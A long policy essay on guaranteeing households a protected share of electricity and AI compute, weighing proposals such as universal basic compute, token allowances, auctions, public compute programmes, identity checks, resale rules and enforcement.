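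Finally, data centres may seek a place on the protected list. The UK classified them as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which strengthens their case for priority in a power shortage but doesn't automatically give it to them. Some of that case is sound, because hospitals and emergency services depend on computers in data centres. However, a building that hosts an ambulance dispatch system may also be used to train AI models, and training can usually stop and resume from a saved copy. The law could protect the essential service and require the operator to cut the rest. Texas's exemption is narrower, because it applies only if the danger to life is on the site itself.

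### Who pays

A household can have priority for energy and still be unable to afford its bill. European families had priority for gas throughout 2022 and paid record prices for it. Wholesale electricity markets generally pay every power station the price of the most expensive one running. If demand from data centres means that the most expensive plant running costs 20 cents per kWh instead of 5, the wholesale price rises to 20 cents for homes too, even though no home loses power.

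The cost of reserving capacity can also rise. In PJM's auctions, it went from about $29 per MW per day for 2024/25 to about $333 for 2027/28. If its supplier passed on the full cost, a home that needs 3 kW at peak times would pay about $30 a month at the higher price, up from less than $3. The $333 price was the maximum allowed under a cap that FERC agreed in April 2026 to extend to later auctions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). The cap limits bills but doesn't determine who loses power if the capacity isn't delivered.

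PJM's August plan tried to address both problems. From the 2029/30 auction, PJM would have excluded uncovered data centres when calculating how much capacity to buy, so their demand would not have raised the auction price. But they would still have bought electricity in ordinary hours, which could have raised the hourly price.

New power lines raise the same issue. If a data centre needs $500 million of grid upgrades and the utility spreads the cost over 5 million customers, each pays $100. If the utility bills the data centre instead, those customers pay nothing unless the company cancels the project after construction begins. The US Department of Energy has urged PJM to track delayed and cancelled projects so that it can charge the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Consumer advocates from five states complained that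 FERC's June order to PJM did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

Being served first can still cost households money. Under PJM's plan, data centres might have received credits for cutting their use in an emergency, and the states would have decided how to divide the cost among customers. Unless a state ruled otherwise, households could have ended up paying for those credits.

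## Compute allowances, vouchers and public computing capacity

A household can have first claim on electricity and still be unable to afford much AI. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, describes paying OpenAI $20 a month for ChatGPT and still running out of tokens, after which it won't respond for hours or days. The next plan up costs $100 a month for five times as many tokens. O'Malley admits that this is only annoying for a writer with a mortgage. It could seriously disadvantage poor people if everyone else had AI agents managing their money and dealing with the benefits office.

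Several people and companies have proposed guaranteeing everyone some access to AI. Their proposals differ mainly in what each person would hold.

### Altman's slice of GPT-7

On a podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wondered whether "universal basic compute" might be better than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity of GPT-7, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. TechSpot noted that Altman never gave further details.

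The size of each person's share depends on which chips are shared and among whom. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and shares them equally among 8 billion people. Each person gets one four-hundredth of a chip, or 1.8 hours of chip time a month. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that is worth $5.40. If half of those chips were shared among 340 million Americans instead, each would get about 21 hours a month, worth $64. In both cases companies would have to rent every chip they used from the public, so any realistic share would be much smaller.

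Small compute allowances become more useful when people pool them. If a million people each donated 1.8 hours of chip time, cancer researchers would have the equivalent of 2,500 chips for a month.

People could resell their slices, so the plan would work much like a rent dividend. Most would probably sell to AI companies, just as schools leased their spectrum to carriers. By Song's reasoning, the slices will keep their value only if people want more compute than there is.

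Altman has since moved towards ownership. In July 2025 he preferred "universal basic wealth", an ownership share in AI's growing output, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. In spring 2026 he called for "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

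Compute and shares would protect people against different things. If competition wiped out AI companies' profits while chips stayed scarce, shares would pay nothing, but a slice of compute would keep its rental value. If one company's model pulled far ahead of the rest, its shares could rise sharply while the rent on an ordinary chip barely moved. Owning shares also doesn't give people a right to use AI.

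### Frazier's Token Floor

*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a monthly allowance of AI tokens for every American. Frazier imagines Maria, a taqueria owner in Laredo whose landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice and whose insurer uses AI to deny her claim. Maria has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges.

Under the plan, Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers. Maria could spend her allowance with any of these providers, on legal help, translation or whatever else she needed. Frazier prefers this to Altman's slice of GPT-7 because it would not make everyone depend on one private company.

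Congress could raise the money either by charging the largest AI providers a percentage of their revenue or by redirecting part of the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet access. Bode (2026) puts the fund at $8 billion a year, which comes to about $2 a month for each American. Buying everyone a $20-a-month plan at list price would cost about $82 billion a year. Redirecting the fund would also take money from rural homes, schools and libraries that need an internet connection before they can use any tokens.

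Maria's allowance would be most useful for tasks with a natural end, such as translating a letter or finding out what her lease says. In a lawsuit, though, the outcome depends partly on how much the other side spends. If her allowance covers one hour of an AI agent's work and her landlord can pay for a hundred, she is better off than with no help but may still lose.

### Zuckerberg's auction

In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto promising free versions of Meta's AI to billions of people. Anyone who wants more compute would pay through a "dynamic auction mechanism", which is supposed to give everyone the lowest possible price while directing capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable.

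Suppose Meta has room for three more large tasks tonight. Three companies bid $50, $40 and $30, and a tenant facing eviction bids $20, all she can spare. If the winners pay the highest losing bid, the price is $20 and the tenant gets nothing. Twenty dollars is the lowest price at which demand fits the capacity, but the auction measures value by what people can pay. Daly makes the same objection in *The Future is for Everyone*, and Weitzman's model shows that it matters most when incomes are very unequal and needs are similar.

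An auction still has advantages over a flat subscription. O'Malley's plan cuts off when the allowance runs out, even if chips are idle. An auction could make compute very cheap at quiet times, which would help people whose tasks can wait.

Zuckerberg argues that spreading AI widely keeps power in balance. He says the courts would become less fair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everybody had one. But he expects compute to remain finite, so the lawyers would be equal only if each had similar resources, and the auction would let the richer side buy more compute.

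Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, replies that whoever controls the infrastructure decides who gets access. She cites an estimate that a few of the largest cloud companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Meta promises to devote most of its compute to people's individual goals, but Meta would decide how much and could later change that decision. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg worries about centralisation more than any other specific risk, but Goodman thinks the manifesto overlooks the concentrated control of compute.

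Her remedies come from the law of railways and telephones. Companies that control compute might have to serve customers without discrimination, connect with rival systems, or act as common carriers, which must serve anyone on reasonable terms. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists universal access and fair prices among the traditional aims of such law. These rules could stop a provider from giving Maria worse service than a similar customer, but on their own they would not pay for any of her tokens.

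### Access to AI as a right

*Access to Generative AI* (Reslan, Malfacini and Chen, 2026) suggests that access to a technology starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people can't take a meaningful part in society without it. By this test, access to a basic chatbot could become a right long before access to an agent that works all night.

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) gives a different reason for guaranteeing access, arguing that AI's outputs derive largely from publicly produced knowledge and so should not be available only as a commercial service. The proposed right also protects future generations, because unlimited use would consume too many resources. But if the public is owed something for its knowledge, a share of the profits might repay it just as well as a right to use the product.

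OpenAI has adopted the language of rights too. *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025), by its head of policy, argues for treating access to AI as a right. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper puts access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI had lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a 2024 bill that included a public computing cluster called CalCompute. OpenAI may have objected mainly to the bill's safety rules or to regulation by individual states. California revived CalCompute in a 2025 law, but building it depends on future budgets.

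None of these arguments yields an amount, so a right based on them could be as hard to enforce as South Africa's right to water.

### Public compute for researchers and companies

Existing public programmes mostly serve researchers and companies rather than households. In 2023 a US government task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing time and data. The pilot that began in January 2024 was much smaller and relied on existing federal computers and company donations. Nvidia pledged $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot has supported hundreds of projects, but donors don't have to renew their gifts.

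Credits cost a provider less than their face value, and recipients learn to use that provider's tools. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offered researchers grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its own models.

India instead lowers the price of computing. In 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The government pays up to 40 percent of the cost when start-ups, students and researchers rent chips from private companies. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of roughly ₹65 (75 US cents) an hour. Spending has been slow, and the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore.

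Sarvam AI, which the Indian government had chosen to build a national language model, received about ₹99 crore of the first ₹111 crore of its chip subsidy. Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, and Sarvam had 4,096 for six months, so its share is not proof of favouritism. But it shows how easily a few big projects can absorb a fund meant to widen access.

The European Union and its partner countries have a joint budget of about €7 billion for supercomputers from 2021 to 2027. Small companies can use some of these machines free for AI work. They can get up to 5,000 chip-hours with little paperwork, enough to run seven chips for a month, and experts review larger requests. Elections can disrupt public capacity. In Britain, a new government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024, and ten months later promised up to £750 million for a replacement.

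In China, at least 17 cities had announced compute vouchers for companies by early 2024, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. Shanghai set aside ¥600 million ($84 million) for them in 2025. Shenzhen offers up to ¥500 million a year and pays half of a company's contract, or 60 percent for a start-up, so the vouchers help only companies that can pay the rest.

The vouchers also help the owners of data centres. Chinese local governments and investors had built so many that in 2025 utilisation was often only 20 to 30 percent. Some developers were reportedly more interested in the cheap electricity and land that came with a data centre than in computing, and a few sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit. Vouchers can put idle chips to use while taking little from anybody else, but they also rescue investors who built in the wrong place.

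### Paid chatbots for whole populations

A few governments have considered buying chatbot subscriptions for the public. In 2025 British newspapers reported that Altman and the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had discussed giving every resident ChatGPT Plus. This would have cost up to £2 billion, or about £29 per person per year, compared with a list price of £240. The talks went no further. Early reports that the United Arab Emirates would give all its residents the same subscription were wrong.

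Smaller schemes have gone ahead. Estonia began giving about 20,000 secondary-school students access to AI tools in September 2025, with training for their teachers. Malta has offered residents a year's paid subscription if they complete a short course on AI.

A subscription is easy to hand out but doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of compute. The provider can change the usage limits or the model during the year. When the year ends, residents who have come to depend on it must pay or go back to the free version.

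### Bitcoin miners and absent customers

People misuse free computing when they can turn it into money. In 2014 the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, a US research funder, described a researcher who had used over $150,000 worth of supercomputer time to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. Much less would have been wasted if the researcher had been allowed to sell the time to another laboratory.

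Bitcoin miners also exploited free accounts at companies that test software. In 2021 one of them, GitLab, began asking new free users for a credit card to prove who they were. A government that did the same for a compute allowance would shut out many of the people it wanted to help.

Providers can cheat too, especially if the state pays them for every registered user. Lifeline, the part of the Universal Service Fund that helps poor households pay for phone service, gives companies $9.25 a month per customer. Sprint claimed this subsidy for about 885,000 people who weren't using their phones, which would come to around $8 million a month. It paid $200 million to settle the case in 2020. In 2017, government auditors reported that they could not confirm the eligibility of 36 percent of the 3.5 million Lifeline customers they checked. An AI company could likewise bill the Treasury for unused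 allowances, unless the Treasury paid only for tokens people had used.

Unused allowances waste capacity even when nobody has cheated. The US Department of Energy's supercomputer centres take back part of a project's computing time if the project uses it too slowly. This works for scientists with yearly plans, but it would be harsh on someone who rarely uses AI and suddenly needs it to deal with an eviction notice.

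### Why compute is hard to guarantee

Unlike water and land, chips do not remain useful for generations. The American supercomputer Summit was the world's fastest in June 2018 and was shut down in November 2024. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. A government that bought $1 billion of chips that lasted five years would have to spend another $200 million a year to maintain the same stock.

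The price of a given result can also fall fast. In March 2026 Altman said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper in roughly 16 months, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. A monthly right to the number of answers that $20 bought at the start of that period would have cost the provider 2 cents by the end, while $20 in cash would have bought 1,000 times as many answers. A compute allowance defined as a fixed number of today's answers could soon be almost worthless, unlike a fixed amount of electricity.

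But people like O'Malley still run out of tokens. As old tasks become cheap, people find new ones that need more compute, and the best AI remains expensive. Someone whose opponents, employers and competitors all use the newest models needs access to comparable ones, so the guarantee has to keep up with the newest models.

A household can read its electricity meter, but it has no comparable way to tell whether an AI service is giving it a weaker model. In 2024 the Stanford researchers Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Eleven produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. A provider may have an innocent reason, such as using a technique that makes a model run faster, and may not know about the problem. In August and September 2025, bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for several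 weeks before the company identified the causes.

Compute also needs electricity. With cooling, a typical AI chip of recent years draws about 1.4 kW, so 7 chip-hours a month use about 10 kWh. This is small beside a household block of 300 kWh, but the energy and compute guarantees can conflict, because a rule that cuts power to data centres first in a shortage also cuts off the compute allowances they supply.

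### Four units for a compute allowance

A law could define the allowance in chip-hours, operations (the individual calculations a chip performs), tokens, or a share of a fleet's capacity. The choice matters because chips and software improve. Suppose that over four years a fleet replaces all its chips and doubles their number, each new chip performs four times as many operations an hour as an old one, and better software needs only a tenth as many operations to produce a token of the same quality. The fleet can then produce 2 × 4 × 10 = 80 times as many tokens an hour as before.

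| Allowance fixed in | Output after four years | Part of the fleet it takes up, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the newest chip | 40 times as much | One half |
| Operations | 10 times as much | One eighth |
| Tokens of the original quality | The same | One eightieth |
| Share of the fleet | 80 times as much | The same |

A right in chip-hours must specify the chip. If the provider may use its oldest chips, the holder gets only 10 times the original output, no more than with a right in operations. Operations are also an inexact unit, because low-precision ones are cheaper to provide than high-precision ones. Chips also complete far fewer operations than they are rated for when they generate text, because they spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

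Tokens are the easiest unit for people to see on a bill. Altman notes that their cost varies with the size of the model and how much reasoning it uses. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Some older models needed over ten times as many tokens for certain languages as for the same text in English, so equal allowances would have let speakers of those languages process much less text.

A share of the fleet protects people best against being left behind. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, is a precedent. Half its capacity belongs to the European partnership that helped pay for it, and the contributing countries share the other half. But a share guarantees no minimum, because the allowance shrinks if the fleet does. An owner could also move its best chips to another company that owes the public nothing, so someone would have to audit the inventory.

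Few people would know how to use a hundred-millionth of a data centre, but the law could still define the right as a share, which the provider would convert each month into tokens on a model that customers also pay for. The number of tokens would then rise as the technology improved, and the provider would find it harder to give holders a model that no paying customer wanted.

### Cash, vouchers or more supply

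Weeks argues for cash payments funded by taxes, because people can't pay rent with compute. People can vote to change a public payment, whereas an allowance from a company makes them customers who must accept its terms. Altman made part of the same case in 2024, when he told the podcast that people would make good decisions if someone gave them money. Cash is also better for those who don't want to use AI. As with electricity, though, the payment would have to keep up with the price of compute.

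Vouchers could turn into a subsidy for AI companies. Suppose users spend $10 billion a month on a fixed supply of compute and the government adds $2 billion in vouchers. If existing users still spend $10 billion, the price rises by 20 percent. Voucher holders get a sixth of the compute, and everyone else gets a sixth less than before. Providers collect the extra $2 billion without supplying any more compute.

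Frazier says the Token Floor would not become a corporate subsidy because people could choose any certified provider. Choice would stop one company from capturing the money, but the industry could still receive it. Frazier's proposed charge on large providers' revenue is a better safeguard. With supply fixed, a $2 billion charge would take back what those providers gained from the vouchers. If the Universal Service Fund paid for the vouchers instead, the providers would keep that gain. If supply can expand, prices would rise less, but the providers' paying customers would bear some of the charge.

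Neither method removes the further risk that taxpayers will end up paying for what people now get free. AI companies already give free versions to hundreds of millions of people, to attract customers or sell advertising, and they could cut these back if the Treasury started paying for basic use. Vouchers should therefore buy something clearly better than the free service.

Altman's answer in 2026 was to "flood the market" with compute. When compute is scarce, either the price rises until the compute goes to rich people, or society decides centrally who gets it, which Altman thinks almost always goes badly. More supply would help everyone who buys compute and avoid having to decide who qualifies. But Altman's company sells compute, and a larger supply gives nothing to people with no money.

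Governments could build some of that supply themselves, but they are spending far too little to affect the market price. Europe's €7 billion over seven years averages €1 billion a year, while the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025. Public computing capacity on that scale can serve selected users but can't stop companies from outbidding everyone else.

Public money might do more good if it went to the parts of AI infrastructure that last. Legal Theory Blog's *Chen & Kshirsagar on Who Will Benefit from GenAI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the abstract of a study of earlier infrastructure booms by Felix Chen and Mihir Kshirsagar. They argue that societies captured the gains when the assets outlasted their builders and regulation stopped concentrated owners from taking the later benefits. Chips don't last long, but buildings, power lines and grid connections can serve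 several generations of them. A government that owned these longer-lasting assets could lease them to AI companies and require a share of whatever compute the companies installed, renewed each time they replaced the chips.

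## Working out a reserve of energy or compute for people

The choices in a guarantee affect one another, so they are easier to judge in a complete scheme. Suppose the United States let every resident buy 5 kWh of electricity a day at 20 cents per kWh. That price would rise only with general inflation, however high the market price went. Two people living together could buy about 300 kWh a month on these terms.

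### How much electricity to set aside

The US had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). The country generated 4,429 billion kWh of electricity that year, and homes bought 1,515 billion kWh, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Homes therefore used about 12 kWh per person per day, and the guarantee would cover roughly 40 percent of that.

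The size of the reserve is

341.8 million people × 5 kWh × 365 days ≈ 624 billion kWh a year

This is 14.1 percent of generation. The true share would be nearer 15 percent, because power lines lose about 5 percent of electricity on the way to customers.

The law could instead promise people 14.1 percent of whatever the country generates, divided equally. Under both promises, each person gets 5 kWh a day at first, but the amounts differ once supply changes. The table assumes a constant population.

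| | Supply in 2025 | Supply doubles | Supply falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity: amount per person | 5 kWh a day | 5 kWh a day | 5 kWh a day |
| Fixed quantity: share of supply needed | 14.1% | 7.0% | 17.6% |
| Fixed share: amount per person | 5 kWh a day | 10 kWh a day | 4 kWh a day |

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Use of electricity* projects that demand will grow by about 2 percent a year to 2050. At that rate, demand would take 35 years to double. If the population grew by 10 percent in the meantime, the fixed share would provide 9.1 kWh per person instead of 10.

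A fixed quantity protects people better in a shortage and requires only slightly larger cuts in other use. If supply fell by a fifth, keeping the full 5 kWh for each person would reduce all other use by 23 percent instead of 20 percent.

A fixed share lets people benefit from growth, but a family doesn't need twice as much electricity just because data centres have doubled the country's supply. It would probably sell most of the extra 5 kWh. The state could provide the same income more simply through a rent dividend. A fixed share also depends on what counts as supply. If data centres generated half of the new electricity on their own sites and the law didn't count it, people would get 7.5 kWh a day instead of 10.

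For electricity, a fixed quantity therefore seems the better choice, with regular reviews that can raise it but not lower it. The law would also have to limit how much people could use at once. If people used the reserve evenly over the day, it would need 71 GW. If everyone used their 5 kWh in the same five evening hours, it would need 342 GW, more than a quarter of the country's generating capacity.

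### How much compute to set aside

The same calculation for compute starts with the energy used per token, for which Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, use a middle estimate of 0.0005 watt-hours. An allowance of 100,000 tokens a day, or roughly 75,000 words, would then use 0.05 kWh a day, one hundredth of the electricity guarantee. For the whole population, that is 6.2 billion kWh a year. Litowitz and colleagues cite projections that AI in the US will use 165 to 326 billion kWh in 2028, so the allowance would use 2 to 4 percent of that.

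These figures are rough because published estimates of the energy per token range from 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, which would put the total between 1.2 and 25 billion kWh. By the same paper's estimates, the electricity that American AI used in 2024 could have produced hundreds of times as many tokens as people consumed, which suggests that chips, not electricity, limited AI that year. A compute reserve should therefore set aside capacity on working chips as well as the power to run them.

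A guarantee of a fixed number of tokens would soon be out of date. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that the world used about 125 tokens per person per day in mid-2024. A year later, Google's models alone were processing about 4,000. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the second may include text given to the models as well as text they generated. Even so, a legislature that had guaranteed ten times the 2024 average would have promised people less than a third of what Google was processing per person a year later.

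The illustrative compute right is therefore a 3 percent share of the capacity that each large AI provider uses to serve customers, divided equally and converted every month into tokens on a current model.

### Who has to supply it

The first option for obtaining the electricity is to require every power company to sell 14.1 percent of its output for the guarantee at 20 cents per kWh. This costs the companies nothing while the market price is 20 cents. If AI pushes the price up to 70 cents, they earn an average of 63 cents per kWh, which still leaves a strong incentive to build plants. The law could exempt plants smaller than 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar panels, because they produce only about 2 percent of the country's electricity.

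Under such a duty, a company whose plant breaks down has to buy replacement power. If it owes 100 million kWh at the protected price of 20 cents and the market price is 70 cents, it loses $50 million. The duty could also ruin companies that have done nothing wrong. If the market price has risen because gas is expensive, a gas plant makes no extra profit and can't afford to sell at 20 cents. The protected price would then need an adjustment for fuel costs.

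A duty on data centres alone would not raise enough electricity. Even if their electricity use reached the highest projection for 2028, they would have to supply households with almost 2 kWh for every kWh they used for AI. But AI providers are the obvious source for the compute allowance.

The second option is for the state to own the power stations. Public and federal bodies already make 15 percent of US electricity sales, almost exactly the size of the reserve. But homes and businesses in places such as Los Angeles already use that electricity, so the reserve would need new public plants that produce 78 percent as much as all the country's nuclear reactors do now. When a public plant fails, taxpayers or its other customers pay for the replacement.

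Finally, the state could buy the electricity on the market and resell it at the protected price. This is the quickest option to set up, but taxpayers bear the whole price risk. At a market price of 70 cents, the state would lose 50 cents on each kWh, or $312 billion a year. It could recover that amount by taxing the companies' extra revenue at 14.1 percent, which would leave them in the same position as the duty to sell would. The choice between a duty and a purchase therefore matters less than whether the state also collects the tax. Without the tax, the state may be unable to afford the guarantee in the years when people need it.

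The illustration combines two of these methods. The local utility owes each resident the electricity, and power companies owe the utility their 14.1 percent. If a company defaults, the state buys replacement power at once and reclaims the money later. But in a shortage there may not be enough power to buy, so the grid operator must also cut supply to large users before homes.

### Who holds the right

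Each resident would hold the right from birth or arrival in the country until death, so nobody could inherit or accumulate it. Parents could use a child's share but not sign it away.

For electricity, the state needs a register that links each person to one address. It could then credit the meter at that address without requiring anyone to apply. A tenant whose landlord holds the account, or someone living in a hostel, could receive the value of the allowance in money instead. If the market price were 70 cents per kWh, the payment would be $75 a month, the difference between the $105 that 150 kWh would cost on the market and the $30 it would cost at the protected price.

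Compute is harder to reserve for each person because one person can open many accounts. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites Meta's estimate that about 10 percent of its monthly users are duplicate accounts and 4 percent are false ones. An allowance with a resale value would attract many more of both.

Proof-of-personhood systems try to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a digital certificate that each issuer gives a person only once. Holders can prove to a website that they have one without revealing their name, and must renew it from time to time in case someone has stolen or bought it. But a person could get certificates from five issuers and claim five compute allowances, so an entitlement needs a single issuer or a shared check for duplicates.

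Several systems of this kind already exist or are close to launch. World, a company Sam Altman co-founded, offers three levels of checking: a selfie, a government ID, or an iris scan at a device called an orb. Each business using World chooses which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A selfie would be too weak for a valuable allowance, since AI tools can already fake a picture of someone holding a driving licence. Iris scans are harder to fake but have met more resistance. World has about 18 million sign-ups, and at least ten countries have banned or investigated it, according to Snow's *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (2026).

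Porcelli proposes building on the identity wallet that every EU country must offer its residents free of charge. Applied to a compute allowance, it would work like this:

1. A person's wallet shows their state identity to one registered issuer.
2. The issuer gives them a limited number of anonymous, single-use proofs, such as 30 a month.
3. The person hands one proof to an AI provider and receives a day's allowance.
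4. The provider can check that the proof is genuine but can't tell who is using it.

This would keep questions about an illness or a lawsuit separate from a person's legal identity. The per-person limit isn't secure yet because it depends on a wallet feature that would stop someone from returning to the issuer under a new pseudonym. The scheme would also leave out anyone without a state identity.

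Strict identity checks can exclude many people who are entitled to help. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that when India introduced biometric checks into its largest welfare programme, corruption fell but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point. Critics led by Jean Drèze argued on the website Ideas for India that summaries of the research wrongly implied there was experimental evidence that the checks had reduced theft.

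When everyone gets an equal allowance, wrongly excluding someone does more harm than accepting a duplicate claim. If 1 percent of claims were duplicates, each person's allowance would fall from 5 kWh to 4.95 kWh, but if the checks wrongly excluded 1 percent of residents, 3.4 million people would get nothing. The state should therefore keep supplying anyone who fails a check while it investigates.

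### Brokers and AI agents

Even a perfect identity check can't show whether a person is acting for someone else. Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019, paid each verified person an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, participants around the world took a test at the same time, with two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Few people could do this for more than one account, and bots failed.

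Yet Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that 23 groups controlled at least 40 percent of Idena's accounts and 48 percent of its rewards by May 2022. Organisers, whom they call puppeteers, typically paid people to pass the test and kept the keys to their accounts. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per session. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman owned some of its currency, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

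Something similar happened when World paid people to have their eyes scanned. In Berlin in spring 2024, recruiters gave homeless people and refugees cheap phones and offered them up to €50 for a sign-up worth $100 to $150 in cryptocurrency (DL News' *Worldcoin's eyeball-scanning stations were gamed by hustlers who exploited the homeless*). World told staff to turn away people who couldn't explain why they had come. A public scheme could not do that, because a refugee who doesn't understand the system has the same right as anyone else. In 2023 Gizmodo cited a report that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for data from people in Cambodia and Kenya. World said the buyers were getting verified IDs, not iris scans.

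AI agents make this business cheaper to run, since software could log in to 100,000 accounts every day and spend or sell their allowances. World now lets a verified person register many agents under one ID, and Unchained reports that websites can then confirm that an agent acts for a unique human. If the allowance belongs to the person, a thousand agents registered under one ID share a single allowance, but this doesn't stop a broker who has paid a thousand people to use their IDs.

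Idena did discourage outright sales of accounts. It locked up 20 percent of each person's earnings, and withdrawing this money destroyed the account, so a buyer risked paying for an account that the seller could destroy right after the sale. A state could make deals even riskier for brokers by letting people reclaim their allowance in person at any post office, whatever they had signed. It should also refuse to enforce contracts for future allowances, and pay resale money only into an account in the holder's own name.

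### Three rules for resale

Suppose a poor resident is entitled to 150 kWh in a 30-day month and uses 100. The market price is 70 cents per kWh. The resident also owes $5,000 at 20 percent interest, which costs about $83 a month, and a company offers $5,000 for the right to the resident's electricity for life.

The table compares what the resident pays or receives under each rule. The last row includes the $83 saved by paying off the debt.

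| | Market price 70 cents | Market price later rises to $1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | Pays $70 | Pays $120 |
| No resale | Pays $20 | Pays $20 |
| Resale of one month's unused power | Receives $5 | Receives $30 |
| Right sold for $5,000 | Receives $13 | Pays $37 |

A ban on resale keeps the bill low and removes any temptation to sell, but the resident gains nothing from the 50 kWh they don't use. The power company can sell them at 70 cents per kWh instead of 20 and keep the extra $25, so it has a good reason to lobby for the ban.

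At a price of 70 cents per kWh, monthly resale makes the resident $25 a month better off. The main risk is selling too early. Someone who sold 50 kWh for $35 at the start of the month might have to buy them back for $100 if a cold spell pushed the price to $2 per kWh. To avoid this, the utility could read the meter at the end of the month and pay for any unused kWh.

Selling the right permanently can help a resident with expensive debt. At 70 cents, it leaves them $8 a month better off than monthly resale does. But if the price rises to $1.20, the sale leaves them $67 a month worse off, and they can't reverse it. The offer is also a bargain for the company. At 70 cents, the right is worth $900 a year. Over 40 years, that income is worth about $15,000 today to a buyer that can borrow at 5 percent, but only about $4,500 to someone who borrows at 20 percent. A low-interest public loan would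 let the resident pay off the expensive debt and keep the electricity.

In the illustration, people can therefore sell only what they have left at the end of each month. The same rule would suit compute, with providers buying unspent tokens at the price they charge other customers.

### Making the right enforceable

Electricity meters already record most of what a court would need. Each utility could also publish four monthly totals: the electricity it owed, what residents used, what it bought back and what it failed to deliver. The last three must add up to the first. In a town of 10,000 people, the utility might owe residents 1.5 million kWh in a 30-day month. If they used 1.2 million and the utility bought back 280,000, it failed to deliver 20,000 and would owe residents $14,000 at the market price.

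Someone who loses power for three days misses 15 kWh, worth $10.50 at 70 cents per kWh, but the food that spoils in their fridge may be worth far more. The automatic payment on their next bill should therefore include a fixed sum for each day without power. Any resident, or a group acting for many residents, should also be able to sue for delivery.

Compute needs stronger safeguards because the provider controls how its use is measured. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that compute is very easy to measure and withhold, so private control is the normal outcome. A provider could suspend someone's account in seconds, perhaps by mistake. People should be able to take their allowance to another provider while they appeal. An independent auditor could send identical tasks through guaranteed and paid accounts to check that the answers are equally good.

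A future government could weaken the guarantee without changing the 5 kWh, by raising the protected price, restricting the right to registered poor households, or letting data centres get power first in a shortage. The rules on price, eligibility and priority therefore need the same protection as the quantity. One option is to let the legislature improve them by an ordinary vote but require a referendum to weaken them. A severe emergency might still justify a temporary cut, which should expire after 90 days unless the legislature renews it.

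### The main design choices

| Design choice | Failure it guards against | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews can raise the electricity block but not lower it | The block falls behind what people need | South Africa's free 50 kWh |
| The compute right is a share of current capacity | The promised service becomes obsolete | Cheap internet on Sprint's old network |
| A named utility must deliver the electricity | Nobody has a duty to fulfil the right | *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* |
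| The state enrols every resident automatically | People lose out because they didn't apply | Tribal spectrum licences in 2020 |
| The right ends when the holder dies | Heirs split it into useless fractions | The 40-acre plot with 439 owners |
| People can sell only what is left each month | Large companies buy up the rights | Shaw's spectrum sale to Rogers |
| Utilities publish what they owe and deliver | Nobody can work out what people have lost | The Cobell case |
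| Compensation is automatic and at the market price | The supplier profits from withholding | The Nelson Tenths |
| Only a referendum can weaken the right | A few officials abolish it | The FCC's 2019 vote on school spectrum |
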